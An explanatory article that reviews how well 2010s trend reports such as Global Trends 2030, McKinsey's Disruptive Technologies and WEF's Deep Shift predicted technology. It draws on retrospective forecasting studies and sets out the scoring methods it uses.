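# How well government and think-tank trend reports of the 2010s predicted technology

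## What trend reports are and how their claims can be scored

A trend report is a public document that describes long-run developments and their likely effects. Most belong to strategic foresight, the organised study of possible futures, which aims to inform decisions as well as predict. Intelligence agencies, consultancies and international bodies produced many of these reports in the 2010s, and technology featured prominently in most. Their writers usually looked ahead to 2020, 2025 or 2030. The first two of those years have passed, so a reader in December 2026 can check much of what they wrote.

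### Who wrote the reports, and how

The best-known series is *Global Trends*, from the US National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence. The NIC published an edition every four years from 1997 to 2021, timing each for the start of a presidential term, when officials are drafting national security strategy. It published no edition in 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence announced the closure of the group that wrote the reports. The reports drew less on secret intelligence than one might expect. Gregory Treverton (2021), who chaired the NIC in the second Obama administration, wrote that hardly any secret information helps an analyst looking more than a year or so ahead.

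The analysts therefore sought outside help. According to the foreword to the 2021 edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, the drafting team evaluated earlier editions, consulted widely, commissioned research, wrote a draft, and then collected criticism and revised it. The people consulted included academics, high-school students in Washington and civil society groups in Africa. The Pardee Center, a forecasting group at the University of Denver, has contributed expertise to four editions.

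Expert consultation of this sort is the most common technique in trend reports. Surveys also collect opinions, but report them as numbers. The World Economic Forum (WEF), which runs the Davos meetings, surveyed more than 800 people, including executives, academics and young people, for its 2015 report on technology, according to its *5 ways tech shifts are impacting humanity* (2015). Trend extrapolation takes a quantity measured over time, such as the price of solar panels, and extends its past path. Writers often call a development a megatrend if they regard it as nearly certain to continue in any future.

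Scenarios cover developments that are too uncertain to predict. The writers pick a few large uncertainties, suppose that each turns out one way or another, and describe the world that would result, without claiming that it will happen. The 2021 *Global Trends* has five scenarios set in 2040.

The forecasting technique affects how a report's claims can be checked. Extrapolations and surveys tend to produce a quantity and a year. Consultations produce statements that all participants could accept, often with a hedge, and scenarios produce stories.

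Six cases supply the test:

- *Global Trends 2030*, which the NIC published in 2012
- *Disruptive Technologies* (2013), by the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey
- the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), the report of the survey just mentioned
- the European Union's own report on the world of 2030, from 2012
- the *Global Trends* editions of 2017 and 2021, for their treatment of artificial intelligence
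- a group of forecasts from 2013 to 2018 of how many jobs automation would eliminate

### The defence that nobody was predicting

Most of these publishers would object to having their reports scored. In *Global Trends 2030*, the NIC called predicting the future "an impossible feat", and MGI wrote that its goal was "not to make predictions". Such disclaimers are still standard. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) opens with a reminder that certainty about the future is impossible. *Foresight Myths, Debunked* (2025), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, responds to the charge that futurology is tea-leaf reading by saying that it is not, provided that professionals do it.

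Andy Hines, a futurist who teaches at the University of Houston, explained the reasoning behind the disclaimer in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009). He defined a prediction as a statement that something will or will not happen by a specific date, and a forecast as a statement of how likely it is to happen within some period. He wrote that futurists offer forecasts rather than predictions, as tools for stimulating thought, because the future is too complex for anyone to get right.

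Hines acknowledged that when clients ask about a track record, futurists often try to steer the conversation away from accuracy. Some clients are satisfied, and others politely ask again. He conceded that the profession often has no credible answer. Many forecasts are confidential, old ones become outdated, and nobody has much incentive to review them, since a client acts on a forecast, or doesn't, around the time it arrives.

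The sharpest reply came from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had spent two decades measuring how often experts are right. Their article *Trending Upward* (2012), in the magazine *Foreign Policy*, appeared three months before *Global Trends 2030* and reviewed the earlier editions. It opened with a line from 1997: "The next 15 years will witness the transformation of North Korea". This was a prediction with a date, despite what the NIC has since said about prediction being an impossible feat. The transformation was expected to end military tension on the peninsula. Fifteen years later the regime had changed little and had tested nuclear weapons.

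Horowitz and Tetlock complained more about sentences that could never be proved wrong. *Global Trends 2025* contains the word "could" 220 times and "maybe" 36 times. *Global Trends 2015* devotes a page to possible shocks, from turmoil in Egypt to an alliance of China, India and Russia, and the list is so varied that somebody could claim success whatever happened. Readers take "could" to mean anything from an almost zero chance to one above 50 per cent, so an outsider cannot tell how much uncertainty the experts saw or evaluate their accuracy.

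Horowitz and Tetlock praised the reports' writing and range of outside experts, and the way they made officials think beyond the week's news. They regarded the caveats as healthy modesty. They agreed with the NIC that the task is difficult, and allowed that fifteen or twenty years may be too far ahead to predict. Tetlock's research, which The Washington Times (2012) summarised when *Global Trends 2030* came out, covered 284 experts and roughly 28,000 predictions. The experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation, and their accuracy fell off beyond one year.

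They disagreed with the NIC, however, about how to respond to the limits of foresight. They wanted analysts to attach probabilities to their claims and score them over decades, in classified files if the politics required it, so that those limits would at least be known. Tetlock used the term "accountability ping-pong" for the alternative, in which forecasters respond to an embarrassing miss by refusing to forecast.

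Forecasts that come with probabilities are easy to score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − o)² over a set of forecasts, where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 75 per cent scores about 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it does not. A single miss proves little, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 75 per cent fail to happen one time in four. Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could explain this to a congressional subcommittee looking for scapegoats. Little came of the proposal in government, and nine years later Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) still described official forecasting efforts as underdeveloped. The trend reports of the 2010s rarely attached probabilities to their claims, so anyone scoring them has to use a cruder scale.

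Within days, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2012) raised a different objection. A government that believes a forecast may act on it and change the outcome. A warning that people heed then looks like an error, so accuracy is a doubtful measure of a report's worth. The post added that better scores might give officials unfounded faith in long-range forecasts.

The argument that warnings can be self-defeating works well for forecasts of war or state collapse. It also applies somewhat to forecasts of lost jobs, because governments can retrain workers or tax robots. It is much weaker for a claim that some device will be on sale by 2025, since it is hard to think of a trend report that hastened or delayed the smartphone.

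The National Intelligence Council's own practice is also a reason not to exempt entire trend reports from scoring. In its 2021 edition, the Council applied the words "not intended to be predictions" only to its five scenarios. It listed technology, along with demographics, the environment and economics, as an area where "we can offer projections with a reasonable degree of confidence". The McKinsey Global Institute attached dollar values to technologies for the year 2025. The scenarios cannot be marked true or false, and a report may be useful even if many of its details are wrong. But a dated claim about something observable can still be checked, whatever the report's preface says.

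### Kinds of claim

A claim can be scored if its content and date are definite enough for a later reader to judge it true or false. Scorable claims about technology come in three kinds. Capability claims are about what a technology will be able to do, for example that a car will be able to drive itself through a city. Adoption claims are about how widely people will use a technology by a given date, for example that one new car in ten will drive itself by 2030. Impact claims are about a technology's economic or social effects, for example that self-driving vehicles will put a million drivers out of work.

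Each kind of claim depends on the one before. The car has to work before people buy it, and enough people have to buy it before drivers lose their jobs. Each step adds possible causes of failure or delay, such as price, regulation, habit and the response of employers. A forecaster can therefore be right about the car and badly wrong about the labour market, and a single score for "self-driving cars" would hide that.

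An omission is an important development that the writers left out or mentioned only in passing. Horowitz and Tetlock point out that neither of the two *Global Trends* editions before the attacks of 11 September 2001 mentions al-Qaeda. The NIC was also late to recognise China's rise. It wrote in 1997 that internal problems would keep China from becoming the dominant military power in its region by 2010, and in 2000 it wrote much the same about 2015. Horowitz and Tetlock judged both statements technically correct. But the NIC did not fully embrace the idea of a rising China until the edition it wrote in 2004, by which time, they remarked, it was describing the present. Someone who scored only individual statements would count two correct predictions and overlook this delay.

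Omissions are hard to score because every report leaves out nearly everything. It seems fair to count an omission only if the development fell within the report's chosen subject and was large enough that knowing of it would have changed the report's conclusions.

### Verdicts

Each claim gets one of five verdicts, as things stood in December 2026.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | Events matched the substance of the claim by its date |
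| Partly held | One part of the claim came true and another did not, or the outcome fell clearly short of the stated amount |
| Failed | The date passed and the event had not happened, or the opposite had |
| Not yet due | The target year is still ahead and the event could still happen |
| Too vague to score | No observation would settle whether the claim is true |

Timing errors also have a direction. If a technology arrived in 2024, a 2012 forecast that it would arrive in 2020 was too early, and a forecast that it would not arrive before 2030 was too late. These errors call for opposite corrections, and averaging them would make the forecasters' timing look about right. A forecast that the technology would arrive "by 2030" was correct, though the writer may have underestimated the pace.

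Since 2015, an official standard for US intelligence analysts has matched seven expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 per cent. The National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018) reproduces the scale. A forecast that uses "will", "likely" or a stronger term on the scale counts as a claim that the event happens. A bare "could" is not on the scale and is too vague to score, because it means only that something is possible.

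Hedged claims that give a number and a year, such as that a market "could reach" some sum by 2025, are harder to score. Most readers will take the number as an estimate, and the writer presumably expected them to. It is fairer to score the number and record the hedge than to leave the claim unscored because "could" strictly rules nothing out.

### One vague sentence and one definite one

In *Global Trends 2030* the NIC wrote, in a passage that Defense Media Network summarised, that social media and cyber-security "will be large new markets". This claim is too vague to score. It gives no amount and no date beyond the report's general horizon, and "new" was already doubtful in December 2012, when Facebook had more than a billion users and companies had been selling antivirus software for decades. A generous marker would say that the claim held, but any future short of a collapse in both industries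 would have fitted it, so it is not evidence of the NIC's foresight. A claim that could be scored is "Companies will spend more than $200 billion a year on cyber-security by 2030".

In *Deep Shift*, a World Economic Forum survey report, about four in five respondents expected the first implantable mobile phone to be on commercial sale by 2025. The survey used that event as the tipping point for implantable technology. The forecast names a single event and a date, so it can be checked against what was on sale. No such phone was on sale at the end of 2025 or a year later, so the forecast is scored as failed and too early.

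Even this clear case takes some interpretation. Four in five respondents expecting an event is not the same as an 80 per cent probability, since each may have been barely persuaded or quite sure. The WEF was also reporting other people's expectations. The natural reading is to treat the majority's date as the claim and attribute it more to the survey than to the WEF.

### Limits of the method

People who score a forecast already know the outcome, and this biases how they read ambiguous wording. The best protection is to decide from the wording alone what would have made the claim true before checking the outcome. Hindsight also makes it easy to forget how much was obvious at the time. Horowitz and Tetlock noted that many of the early hits in *Global Trends*, such as the continued integration of Western Europe, concerned things already under way in 1997. Treverton reached a similar view in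 2015, when he looked back at *Global Trends 2015* as NIC chair. He recalled in an article for the firm SMA that its writers had done "pretty well" but had used too much straight-line projection. A correct claim therefore deserves credit only for what it predicted beyond the continuation of existing trends.

The choice of cases is another weakness. These are prominent reports from rich and well-connected institutions, not a random sample. Their definite statements are not a random sample either, since writers presumably commit themselves where they feel surest. Estimating a base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true, requires a broader collection, such as the one the consultancy Bryce assembled when it scored a large number of older technology forecasts.

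Reviews of past trend reports are fairly rare. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022), James Wirtz and Roger George observed that scholars and practitioners had spent little time studying why some long-range estimates succeed, why others fail and why some developments are missed. They reviewed *Global Trends 2025* and found several analytical biases behind it. The US National Intelligence Council (NIC) commissioned a review of its Global Trends series before writing *Global Trends 2030*, and European Union analysts have also reviewed past errors.

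Last, some target years have not arrived. The American and European reports on 2030 have about four years to run, so their scores are interim. Interim scores can mislead badly. In 2009 Hines graded 107 forecasts that he and two colleagues had made in 1997 about the year 2025. One forecast was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level. Hines rated it "on track", though he remarked that it would not happen if trends at the time continued. He also rated universal online voting in all advanced nations "on track", but in 2025 most of their citizens still voted in person or by post. He gave the forecast that machine learning would surpass human learning a rating of "needs a boost", and progress in the field then sped up greatly.

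Hines was grading his own team's work with sixteen years left, and both facts probably made his scores less reliable. An interim score is safer if it counts only what has already happened. A claim that the world will cross some threshold can count as held once the world has crossed it and is unlikely to cross back. A claim that something would not happen before 2030 has failed if it has happened. Every other claim stays "not yet due", however improbable it looks.

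## What large scorings of older forecasts found

There is a rough base rate for long-range forecasts. In 2018 the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology scored several hundred old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy funds work on long-term problems and wanted to know how far to trust predictions that reach ten or more years ahead. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the firm, reported the results in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018).

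Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents, partly for their analytical rigour, so they are probably better than the average forecast of their day. Bryce dropped one, the United Nations' Brundtland report of 1987, because it only cited other people's forecasts. The remaining 16 date from 1964 to 2000, and most came from governments or UN bodies. Several closely resemble the trend reports of the 2010s. These include *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute; the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* (1972); two NASA reports on space technology; and the NIC's *Global Trends 2015*.

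### How Bryce scored a forecast

Bryce's analysts extracted 769 forecasts and set aside eight that were too vague or that only linked a cause to an effect. They read "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" as claims that the event would happen, and left out statements with "may" or "could". For the rest, they looked for independent sources showing whether the event had happened and in what year. They settled 435 forecasts, 67 of them using a single authority such as the UN's food statistics.

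A forecast counted as successful if its predicted year was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period, the time from the forecast to the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 could be off by three years, so it succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to happen within that range.

This rule is stricter than the verdict "held" about early arrivals and more lenient about late ones, because "held" requires only that an event had happened by its date. Mullins acknowledged that the 30 per cent figure was subjective. The main comparisons with chance changed little until the margin moved by about 20 points.

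### About one forecast in three came true

Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35 per cent. Some of Mullins's tables add up to 147, but the difference is too small to matter. Population forecasts did best, with 56 successes out of 135, or 41 per cent. Technology forecasts were not far behind, with 47 out of 128, or 37 per cent. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 out of 91, or just under 19 per cent. That gives reason to doubt the dollar values in reports such as MGI's, although Mullins noted that over half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, a technique that did badly in every category.

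Success also varied with the technique behind the forecast:

| Technique | Successes | Forecasts scored | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Two other categories contain only seven and eight forecasts, too few to conclude much from. The success rate was almost the same whatever the length of the forecast, at 34 per cent for ten years, 33 per cent for eleven to twenty, and 36 per cent beyond that.

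### Method and document are tangled together

Mullins concluded that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. That may well be true, but this sample cannot establish it, because 60 of the 61 expert-opinion forecasts came from one report. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote that report for the RAND Corporation in 1964 after surveying panels of specialists.

Some of its forecasts are strange. One was that the military would use a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942. Another was "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although vaccines against particular diseases had been available for decades. Bryce's researchers assumed they were misreading such forecasts. It is therefore unclear whether the 16 per cent reflects expert opinion in general or only this peculiar questionnaire.

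Trend analysis has the same problem. All 37 qualitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. The quantitative ones came almost entirely from three documents: NASA's *Outlook for Space* (19 successes out of 28), a UN report on urban and rural population (17 of 40), and a UN report on agriculture (2 of 10). If accuracy depended mostly on the technique, these rates would probably be closer together.

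The forecasts also differ in difficulty, though each counts equally. NASA forecast that between 1975 and 2000 the American space programme would collect more data in space than it had in 1974, and Bryce marked this a success. NASA also forecast that by 2000 it would be possible to recycle everything a large crew in space needs to stay alive, which nobody has managed.

The two NASA reports also raise the technology score, since 34 of their 65 forecasts succeeded. If Bryce filed all of these under technology, as seems likely, the other technology forecasts succeeded only about 13 times in 63, or one time in five. The NASA reports had an advantage over general trend reports, because NASA largely directed the field they covered.

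### Comparison with a guess

Mullins compared the 35 per cent success rate with that of random guesses, which would succeed 21 per cent of the time when averaged over all forecast lengths from 1 to 36 years. The calculation assumes that each event is equally likely to occur in any of 59 years, the sum of the longest forecast (36 years) and the largest timing error in the trimmed data (23 years). For a forecast of *t* years, the window for success is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so a guess succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6*t*)/59. This gives 12 per cent for ten years and 32 per cent for thirty years.

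Mullins wrote that every technique did better than random guessing. The results support that claim for trend analysis, models and scenarios, but not for expert opinion, which scored 17 per cent after Bryce removed some outliers, four points below the guess. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the data don't show that experts did better than guessing.

The formula also shows that similar success rates at short and long range reflect different amounts of skill. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for a guess. Forecasts beyond twenty years succeeded 36 per cent of the time, but their windows were so wide that a guess would have succeeded roughly 23 to 38 per cent of the time. On these figures, nearly all the evidence of skill is in the shorter forecasts. This conclusion depends on the assumption that every event happens within 59 years, which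 is false, since many never happened at all.

### Too early or too late

Mullins also reported that long-range forecasts are as likely to place an event too early as too late. For most techniques, the events that happened came on average no more than about a year and a half earlier or later than forecast. The exception was the RAND experts, whose events came on average six years sooner than they expected.

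However, a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins used for the statistical tests, 236 concerned events that had occurred by the time of the check. The calculation leaves out the other 187, although their dates had passed and most of the events they predicted will be late if they ever happen. When these are included, the forecasts as a whole tend to be too early. The finding of balance is still useful, but it covers only events that did happen. Nobody could have said in advance whether one of these would come before or after its predicted date.

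### The forecasts that nobody checked

Bryce left about 325 usable forecasts unverified for lack of time or reliable information. The overall success rate would be 20 per cent if all of them had failed and 63 per cent if all had succeeded, though neither extreme is plausible. Still, forecasts that are easy to check tend to be about quantities that some agency measures, and these may also be easier to predict.

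The evidence for a single report can be thin. Bryce validated only one forecast from *Global Trends 2015* and scored it as a failure, so the report ranks last with a score of zero. But the forecast covered fifteen years with a margin of four and a half, so it could still have come true within the margin when Bryce finished in July 2018. The zero is therefore not evidence about the NIC's accuracy either way. According to a note in the project's own spreadsheet, the whole source "needs to be excluded". The analysts also found the report's language clear and committed, whereas Horowitz and Tetlock had complained that the series was full of hedges.

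### Scorings of technology forecasts alone

Bryce, then called the Tauri Group, had developed its method on technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. The first round, in 2011, covered about 300 forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the technique and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Under the same 30 per cent rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those with longer horizons.

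Fye and colleagues also found that expert opinion produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. In the 2018 data, however, 19 of 58 expert forecasts eventually came true, compared with 52 of 78 from quantitative trends. This contradiction may mean little, because nearly all of those experts were Gordon and Helmer's.

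In a second, larger round in 2012, the team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and was able to verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of eight forecasting techniques beat a random guess. Numerical trends did best, and short-term forecasts beat longer ones. Forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the data did not show why. In 2012 and again in 2018, the team tried and failed to build a formula that would predict from a forecast's attributes whether it would come true.

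An earlier scoring had also found that computing forecasts did better than others. Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) listed one hundred technological innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the falling cost and growing power of computers, which by 1967 were already steady trends that anyone could extend.

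The most favourable result comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020, from sources that ranged from a Brookings Institution book to a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated how far each had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Of the forecasts, 81 per cent were rated at least half true. By Kott and Perconti's count, 89 per cent had at least pointed to a promising line of research.

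Accuracy again varied by type of technology, averaging 0.87 for forecasts about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

The figure is 76 per cent here and 14 per cent in the study by Fye and colleagues in good part because the teams asked different questions. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if someone, in any country, had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it even experimentally. It did not have to be widely adopted, and it could arrive at any time up to 2020. They argued that this is the right test of a technology forecast, because adoption also depends on markets and on whether a war breaks out. In the terms used for the 2010s reports, they scored claims about capability, not adoption or impact.

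Other choices also helped the score. Kott and Perconti excluded vague statements and turned conditional ones ("possible, if sufficient progress is made") into plain assertions. Some of the 81 forecasts nearly contradict each other. One source predicted lasers that could shoot down aircraft and another predicted no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, so one of the two was likely to be right. The assessors worked two years before the target date, so the score is interim, and they were Army employees judging the foresight of a community close to their own. Kott and Perconti thought the most serious gap was that they had not counted technologies that appeared by 2020 and that nobody had predicted. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for the NATO Defense College, they still put accuracy at 76 per cent or better.

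Evidence on adoption is scarcer. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast, a long-running project that forecasts when a technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. Its director, William Halal, reported in 2013 that forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. That would be remarkably accurate, but the figure seems to rest on experts' opinions of whether a technology had reached the threshold.

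### How much the scorings can show

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was "difficult to learn much of value" from past exercises. He included the studies by Fye and colleagues, Albright, and Kott and Perconti in that judgement.

Vague wording was one reason. The RAND panel of 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. The forecasters also usually didn't say how confident they were, which makes their results harder to judge, because being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence but bad for someone who claimed 90 per cent.

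Muehlhauser's most damaging objection is that scorers could rarely correct for how hard the questions were. A forecaster can build a good record with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years' time. To adjust for difficulty, a scorer would need to know how a simple method, such as a straight-line extrapolation or a poll of educated people, would have done on the same questions, and hardly anyone recorded that. Muehlhauser did not find the random-guess calculations in the Bryce studies a convincing substitute. He added that the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since as far as he could tell nobody connected with even the most famous exercises had ever gone back to check the forecasts. Without a controlled experiment, a difference in accuracy between two techniques may come from the people or the questions involved.

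These objections weaken the rankings of techniques more than the overall success rate. The rankings were already doubtful, mostly because the effects of method and document were hard to separate. Bryce took "will" and "likely" to mean a chance above 60 per cent, and about 35 per cent of those forecasts came true within their windows. Kahn and Wiener called a hundred innovations very likely, and fewer than half arrived on time. The difficulty of the questions does not explain these results, because forecasters who knew how hard the questions were would have used weaker words. The unverified forecasts and narrow windows could account for some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

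Muehlhauser thought the best prospect for firmer evidence was Tetlock's study of expert predictions, in which experts gave probabilities in answer to precise questions. The results published in 2005 mostly covered horizons of one to five years. Tetlock and colleagues released results for longer horizons in 2023, but the questions concern world politics, not technology.

Most reports of the 2010s looked ten to eighteen years ahead, and the right base rate for them depends on the type of claim. Past scorings suggest that a forecast that a technology will reach some milestone around a certain year is right between one time in seven (Fye and colleagues, beyond ten years) and two times in five (Bryce's technology forecasts, including NASA's). For a capability claim, which states only that somebody will have a working version by then, three times in four is a better guide, and the rate is higher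 in computing. A 2013 report that got a third of its claims right would therefore be ordinary if they were dated milestones but poor if they were capability claims.

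## Global Trends 2030, by the US National Intelligence Council (2012)

Most technology claims in Global Trends 2030 are about what machines and methods would be able to do by 2030. Past scorings suggest that about three in four claims of this kind come true. The NIC also had an unusual advantage, because it had just read an outside review of the mistakes in earlier editions of the report.

### How the NIC wrote it

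Mathew Burrows, counselor of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), was the main author of *Global Trends 2030*. His team held meetings in ten American states, took a draft to nearly twenty countries and ran a public blog with more than 140 posts. The University of Denver's forecasting group supplied long-range projections, and the consultancy McKinsey modelled economic growth in the report's four scenarios. The NIC called the report the most widely disseminated edition in the series' history.

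Global Trends 2030 gave technology more space than earlier editions had, with a separate section of fifteen pages. For this section, the team consulted scientists at NASA and at the Sandia and Oak Ridge national laboratories, as well as entrepreneurs and consultants in Silicon Valley and Santa Fe. Two specialists from Strategic Business Insights advised on disruptive technologies. The section was based mostly on these consultations, with some projections taken from other organisations.

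The NIC distinguished its megatrends from six "game-changers", whose course it thought far less certain. It listed technology as a game-changer and asked whether breakthroughs would come in time to raise productivity and relieve the strain that population growth, urbanisation and climate change put on resources. It gave no probability for either answer, but its more detailed claims about technology can be checked. It grouped these into four "arenas": information technology, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health.

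### Thirteen technologies

The NIC summarised thirteen technologies from the four arenas in tables, with a column for each one's "Potential for 2030". The tables are often worded more firmly than the accompanying text. Robots "could eliminate" the need for human labour in some factories according to the text, but in the table they "will". Similarly, the text has drones that "could be in common use" to watch conflicts and borders by 2030, while in the table they "will routinely" do so. An official who read only the tables would have seen these possibilities presented as forecasts.

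The verdicts below apply to the wording of the tables, or to a more definite statement in the text where there is one. They are as of December 2026, four years before the target date.

| Technology | What the NIC expected | Interim verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Data solutions | Organisations will collect, analyse and act on considerably more data | Held |
| Social networking | Networks will evolve as people find new uses for them | Too vague to score |
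| Smart cities | New and developing cities will have partly integrated IT systems | Partly held |
| Robotics | Robots will eliminate human labour in some applications | Held |
| Autonomous vehicles | Drones will routinely monitor conflicts, enforce no-fly zones and survey borders | Partly held |
| 3D printing | Printing begins to replace some mass-produced goods, especially valuable ones | Held |
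| GM crops | Scientists will be able to modify more crops and transfer more traits | Held |
| Precision agriculture | Autonomous tractors will probably begin to do the full range of jobs on large farms by 2022 | Partly held |
| Water management | Micro-irrigation will be too expensive for wide use in developing countries | Partly held |
| Bio-based energy | Non-food biomass will be a growing source of energy | Partly held |
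| Solar energy | Without subsidies, solar might not compete with coal and gas for two decades | Failed (too late) |
| Disease management | Genetic sequencing makes health care more personalised | Held |
| Human augmentation | Fully functional artificial limbs and enhanced sight and hearing will be widely available | Not yet due |

Five of the thirteen claims have held and only one has failed outright, but this makes the NIC's foresight look better than it was. Four of the five (on data, robots, GM crops and sequencing) predicted that trends already strong in 2012 would continue. Most of the more informative errors are in the report's smaller statements that give dates.

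### Computing, cities and robots

Companies and governments collect and analyse far more data than they did in 2012, which was easy to predict. The NIC was more perceptive about the politics. It wrote that fear of an "Orwellian surveillance state" may lead citizens to press governments to restrict or dismantle big-data systems. Six months later, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme in 2015, and the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. The NIC identified the right worry, but its forecast can't be scored as right or wrong because it said only that this "may" happen.

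The NIC did worse where it gave numbers. In a passage on citizens and the state, it projected that the cost of computer memory would fall by 95 per cent and the price of raw data storage by 99 per cent, presumably by 2030, since it gave no year. A gigabyte of hard-disk space cost about five US cents in 2012 and still cost more than one cent in the early 2020s. Memory chip prices also fell much more slowly than projected, and they rose sharply from late 2025 as AI data centres bought up supply. Neither projection is due yet, but both are far off track. Trend extrapolation did best in the scorings of older forecasts, but it failed here because the trends slowed.

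Global Trends 2030 also predicted that by 2015 more people in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Middle East would have access to a mobile network than to electricity at home. This was partly right. It was clearly true of sub-Saharan Africa, where only about two in five people had electricity. In the other three regions most people had both by then, and whether the prediction was true there depends on whether "access" means living within range of a signal or owning a phone. The NIC also wrote that 65 per cent of Africans already had access to smartphones in 2012, which is much too high and probably refers to mobile phones of every kind.

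The prediction that social networks "will evolve" is consistent with any outcome. The NIC did note that the enormous choice on the internet had sometimes narrowed people's perspectives, and that this might increase partisanship and nationalism. One foreign reader of the draft objected to its optimism and gave a stronger warning, that "the Internet could carry irrational things, not only ideology but crazy cults". That warning has proved more accurate than most of the report's discussion of social media.

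The NIC predicted the regional shift in smart-city innovation well but overestimated how integrated the systems would be. It expected innovation to begin shifting from Europe and North America towards Asia, Africa and Latin America by 2030. Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs abandoned a well-known project in Toronto in 2020, while Alibaba has run software that adjusts traffic lights in Hangzhou since 2016, and India built control centres in all hundred cities of a national programme that began in 2015. But most of these systems handle a few services, such as traffic and cameras, rather than the integrated planning, energy and emergency systems that the NIC described.

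The NIC counted about 1.2 million industrial robots in factories in 2012, and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million at the end of 2024. Some production lines run with almost nobody present. The NIC expected automation to reduce rich countries' need for outsourcing and to make Asian manufacturers more competitive. The second effect has been much easier to see, since China now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year.

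Drones watch borders and battlefields, but crewed fighters and ground-based missiles still enforce no-fly zones, so the claim was only partly right. The NIC wrote cautiously that driverless cars "could begin" to relieve congestion and reduce accidents. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but there are too few to have much effect on either.

### Farming and fuel

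The general claim about genetically modified (GM) crops was easy to get right, and it came true. Farmers now grow insect-resistant aubergines in Bangladesh and drought-tolerant wheat in Argentina. Global Trends 2030 also forecast that farmers would likely plant GM canola and rice commercially within five years. But Canadian farmers had already been growing GM canola since the mid-1990s, and by 2012 it made up nearly all of Canada's canola crop. None of the major rice producers had begun planting GM rice by 2017. The Philippines approved it in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024. The rice forecast was too early because GM rice lacked political acceptance, which the NIC itself had called a significant hurdle.

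Global Trends 2030 also described transgenic methods, which move genes from one species to another, as the most promising for food security. In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues had shown that the CRISPR system could cut DNA at a chosen place. Breeders now use it to edit a plant's own genes, and several countries regulate the edited crops more lightly than transgenic ones. The report did not mention CRISPR, but this is forgivable because the result was only six months old.

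Global Trends 2030 was unusually definite about autonomous tractors, predicting that they would probably begin to take on a full range of roles on large farms within five to ten years. In January 2022, at the end of that period, John Deere presented a production tractor that could till a field with nobody in the cab. Tillage is only one of those roles, so the forecast was partly right.

The NIC then asked whether automated machines would ever be affordable on small plots in developing countries, where farmers most needed the gains. It had smaller tractors in mind, but the most successful machine so far has been the spraying drone. DJI, the largest maker, counted about 400,000 agricultural drones in use worldwide at the end of 2024. Many are used on small farms in Asia, often by contractors who spread the cost over many customers.

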